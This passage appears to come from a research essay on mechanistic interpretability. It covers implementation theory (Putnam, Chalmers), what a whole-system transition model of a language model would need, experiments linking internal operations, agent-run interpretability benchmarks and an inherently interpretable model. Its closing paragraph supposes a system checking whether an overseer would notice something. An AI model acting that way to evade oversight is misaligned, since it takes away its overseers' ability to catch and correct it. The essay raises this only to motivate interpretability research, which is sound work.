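Ku knows of only one step that no computer could carry out exactly, which is finding the length of the shortest possible description, and suggests an approximation for it. The rest is computable in principle, though Ku says its complexity may be "super-duper exponentially exponential". Code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one, so only about 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, had automated tests. A reader of the proposal compared it to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that is too demanding to run, and Ku summarises it as "AIXI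 for Friendliness". Even if nobody can run the program, it gives a precise target that methods needing less computation could approximate.

Ku assumes a complete low-level causal model and unlimited computation to search it. Anyone with a language model's weights already has a complete low-level causal model of it, which nobody has for a brain, but they don't have unlimited computation to search it.

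### Why a rock does not run every program

Matching a system's physical states to abstract ones is uninformative if such a match is always possible. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state machine. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains his argument using a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. Putnam divides the rock's history into seven one-minute stages, s₁ to s₇, which have no physical states in common because the rock's exact state never repeats. To show that the rock implements a machine that alternates between A and B, he counts the odd-numbered stages as A and the even-numbered ones as B. The rock then passes through ABABABA, as the machine requires.

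Chalmers objects that this grouping only relabels what happened to occur. In a real implementation, the system would go from A to B however it had reached A, and even if its surroundings had been slightly different. States that the machine never visited on this run also need physical counterparts that would behave correctly.

These demands are easy to meet. Chalmers proves that a system meets them for every machine without inputs if it has a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it. For machines with inputs, a dial and a complete record of past inputs are enough, as long as the system gives the right outputs. A device with such a dial and record that always outputs 0 would therefore count as implementing a machine that tests whether each number is prime and outputs 0 either way.

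A transformer's cache is nearly a record of the text it has processed, because different texts generally leave different caches. With few enough restrictions on how caches are mapped to states, a language model would appear to implement any finite-state machine that gives the same outputs. Similarly, unrestricted abstraction maps can fit any algorithm to a network.

Chalmers's solution is the combinatorial-state automaton. Its state is a list of parts, and its rules determine each part's next value from the current values of all the parts and the input. A physical system implements it only if each part has its own region of the system and the rules hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur in practice. An interchange intervention tests whether the rules hold for such combinations by combining the value of a part from one run with the rest of the state from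 another.

Fake implementations are still possible, but they become extremely large. Each part has to carry a record of all the other parts, so a fake with three parts triples in size at every step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. Chalmers would like to exclude these fakes too and suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

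He also worries that requiring separate regions is too strict, because a computer with virtual memory may keep the same variable in different places at different times. For neural networks, distributed alignment search requires only separate directions, but relaxing the requirement too far allows false matches again, as happened with parasite features.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a reply to Chalmers, Bishop disputes this reliance on what a system would have done. Their wider disagreement is over whether running the right computation is enough to have a mind. Whichever side is right, predicting how a language model will respond to a change requires counterfactuals.

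Passing Chalmers's test doesn't show that a system implements only one automaton. The philosopher Shagrir argues that, on the available theories of implementation, one system could implement several complex automata at once. Chalmers accepts this and compares it to a computer running two programs. This is a bigger problem for Ku, because two equally good decision algorithms for the same brain could imply different values.

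### What a whole-system model would need

Even if everyone agreed on the right parts, nobody could list all their combinations. A system with 300 parts that are each on or off has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A full transition table needs at least one row for each state. A single layer of Kimi K3 has 7,168 numbers, each of which can take many more than two values.

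A usable model has to exploit structure. If a system has 300 parts with two possible values each, and the next value of each part depends on only three parts, then each part needs a table of only eight rows, or 2,400 rows in total. Finding those tables is harder than storing them, because there are about 4.5 million ways to choose three parts out of 300. Once found, the tables give the next state quickly, but finding out whether the system could ever reach a dangerous state may still require searching an enormous number of combinations.

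Besides being compact, a whole-system model would have to meet at least six requirements. No published description of a large language model meets all of them.

| Requirement | How far published work reaches | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A set of states | machines of about ten states recovered exactly from small networks; readable features and neurons in large ones | states for ordinary text, found without knowing the answer in advance |
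| A transition law | laws for small networks trained on known processes, and for types of action in agent logs | a law for how a large model's activations change from token to token |
| Coverage | written descriptions that capture 60–80% of the variation in one layer's activations | a measure of how much of the model's behaviour the states explain |
| Tested interventions | swapping one concept changed answers as predicted on 70% of 50 prompts | tests of several changes at once and of effects over long texts |
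| Speed | probes that run on every token in commercial models | an affordable way to find the law, since running one takes little computation |
| Upkeep | repair of stale probes without new labels | a transition law retested after an update |

Small errors in the transition law add up over many steps. If it gives the right next state 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 100 steps of a 100-step run right only about 37% of the time. A monitor could limit this by rereading the state from the activations at every step, but a forecast can't, because the later activations don't exist yet.

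Coverage is probably the hardest requirement to verify, because some states may appear only after a rare trigger.

### Discovering operations and linking them

In *Latent Assembly*, Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) provide some of the strongest new evidence on transition laws. They searched language models for reusable operations, such as looking up a value or adding two numbers. For each operation, they fitted a way to read a small program state from the activations, a way to write a state into them, and a rule for how the operation changes the state. They then wrote in a state, let the model continue, and checked whether it reached the state the rule predicted.

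The first test used transformers compiled from known programs, so the answers could be checked. Without using the labels, the method compared 12 occurrences of operations in pairs, based on what each one did, and correctly classified all 66 pairs as same or different. Comparing which attention heads each occurrence used gave the right answer for only 33 pairs.

Chen and colleagues also built two versions of a transformer that behaved identically. In one, later layers used the state under study, and in the other they used a duplicate. Changing the state under study had the intended effect in all 64 cases in the first version and in none in the second. This test distinguishes a state the network uses from one that only carries the same information.

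In ordinary language models, they studied prompts containing a small table of records. One prompt asks for Alice's job, which is "doctor", and another, with a different table, asks for Bob's city. They took the activation that follows the choice of record in the first prompt and copied it into the second. The model then answered "Lima", Alice's city in the second table, so the activation carried a pointer to a record, not the answer "doctor". These swaps worked every time in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B, and 83% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B.

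The most ambitious experiment linked three operations that Chen and colleagues had found separately in retrieval, arithmetic and comparison tasks. The new task, on which they did no fitting, was to look up a sensor reading, add a correction and compare the result with an alarm threshold. Software took the internal result of each operation, converted it and wrote it into the input of the next.

| Method | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-4-12B |
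|---|---|---|
| Linked operations | 81% | 81% |
| Correct state supplied to the final comparison | 90% | 80% |
| Direct answer in one pass | 33% | 32% |
| Best control intervention | 31% | 31% |
| Written reasoning | 100% | 100% |

When the researchers redirected the first step to a different sensor, Qwen's final answer matched the new sensor's reading 99% of the time. This is good evidence that each operation used the result of the one before. However, the links were imperfect. Qwen was always right when the reading was above or below the threshold, but it recognised only 42% of the cases where the two were equal. Accuracy on above-or-below questions also fell from 99.3% with two operations to 84.7% with ten.

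These results establish laws for individual operations, but not for how the model itself progresses through a task. The software started each operation and passed results between operations. Qwen could write the correct sequence of operations for all 400 test questions, but that doesn't show that it runs the whole sequence internally when it answers. The researchers also designed the tasks so that the operations would be present. Finding an unknown operation in ordinary conversation would be a much harder test.

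### AI agents as interpretability researchers

If a whole-system model needs thousands of experiments, AI agents will probably have to run most of them. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system of agents that proposes hypotheses, tests them with a library of 32 interpretability methods and revises them based on the results. In the paper's four case studies, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Two benchmarks give a clearer idea of how reliable such agents are.

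In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 small circuits whose correct explanations are known. An agent observes each component's activations, proposes what the component does, designs an intervention to test the proposal, and tries again if the test refutes it. The best agent put 79% of the components in the correct category out of five, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. Another agent described the circuit's overall task correctly 83% of the time. The agents' detailed descriptions of the components were weaker, with a best score of 0.59 out of 1.

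The better agents usually proposed sensible hypotheses but tested them less reliably. They wrote incomplete test plans or code that failed. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but its code ran without error only 52% of the time. The agents also had an easier job than a researcher starting from scratch, because they were given the circuits, which averaged about two components each. In a more realistic case, a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of ten components correctly.

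Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested ten agents on 20 concepts, such as text in Portuguese. The agents had to find the best feature for each concept among 131,072 sparse-autoencoder features at one layer of Gemma-2-9B. They could write test texts and see which features these activated. Tan and colleagues compared the agents' choices with features that experts had selected.

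| Measure | Best agent | Expert's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Separates the concept from similar text | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steers the model towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 | 85.6 |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at recognising a concept, but much worse at finding a feature that changes what the model writes. Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Tan and colleagues limited the steering strength of the agents' features to avoid garbled text, but used a fixed reference strength for the experts' features. But the agents also often misread their own measurements. More capable models generally scored higher (the rank correlation between benchmark scores and a general index of ability was 0.80), so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

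Better tools may not automatically help agents. Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about activations, did not clearly help interpretability agents. Natural language autoencoders did help auditing agents in one test, but only to find a hidden motive, not to build a model of how states change.

### Building readable structure in from the start

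Another approach is to train a model so that part of its computation is readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights and comes from the company Guide Labs. The model generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, filling in several positions at a time.

They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and a program that labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with them. Between the last layer and the output, they added a concept module that splits the activation into three parts:

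h = k + u + ε.

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of directions for labelled concepts. The second, u, is a similar sum for concepts the model learns without labels, and the third, ε, is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible token is exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts. The split is exact, unlike a sparse autoencoder's approximate one, and the model has to use it to produce its output.

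After the model's second stage of training, the concept module accounted for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to the output. That figure includes the unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of the output a person could understand. Removing the remainder ε would have raised the figure to 100%, but Madsen and colleagues kept ε because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

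It is hard to tell how much the concept module reduces capability. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3, and four of them scored more than eight points higher than it did. But those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, and their data and designs differed too. Madsen and colleagues got a fairer comparison by training smaller models with and without the module. They concluded that it causes a small, fixed shift in how performance improves with computation, not a growing penalty. The module made up about 89% of the weights in their smallest models but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Four measures of interpretability also improved with more computation.

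Concepts that could be read from the module were not always useful for controlling the model. After the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts, mostly less frequent ones, never became active in the module, however strongly the researchers added their directions to earlier layers. The main run had not included such additions, so the researchers then trained the model to respond to them. A combined score for expressing the concept in fluent text rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Naming and describing the concept in the prompt had already scored 1.16 on the model before this extra training.

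Madsen and colleagues say their approach doesn't make the whole model transparent. The module shows which concepts contributed to an output, but the layers before it determine which concepts become active. The module therefore provides names for possible states but no rules for the transitions between them. It could make such rules easier to maintain, though, because later versions trained with the same library would keep the same concept names. Researchers could then compare how the concepts follow one another before and after an update.

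### What the disagreement turns on

Optimists can reasonably point out that a language model is a far better subject than a brain, because researchers have full access to it and can have AI agents, which are improving, run the experiments. Researchers also may not need a complete model, since a law that covers only the steps leading to one kind of harm would be useful.

Sceptics can answer that automation speeds up the search without changing what makes it hard. The results showing that circuits are hard to find, and that incompatible explanations can pass the same test, apply to AI agents as much as to people. An agent that misreads its measurements could also produce wrong explanations faster than anyone can check them.

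Much depends on how many operations a large model uses and how cleanly they connect. Nobody has a good estimate of the number, but Chen and colleagues found similar selection and retrieval operations in three families of models, which is encouraging. If a model relied on 50 reusable operations, automated experiments could easily test all 2,450 ordered pairs to see whether one operation can feed the other. With 10,000 operations there would be about 100 million pairs, and checking longer chains or interference between operations would require even more tests.

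Researchers would need more than a list of operations to read a system's values, as Ku proposes. A system could look up a number, add a correction and compare the result with a threshold while monitoring a boiler or while checking whether an overseer is likely to notice something. Researchers would also have to show what the operations work on and which outcomes the system would keep pursuing if its usual route were blocked. None of the experiments on linked operations tested that.
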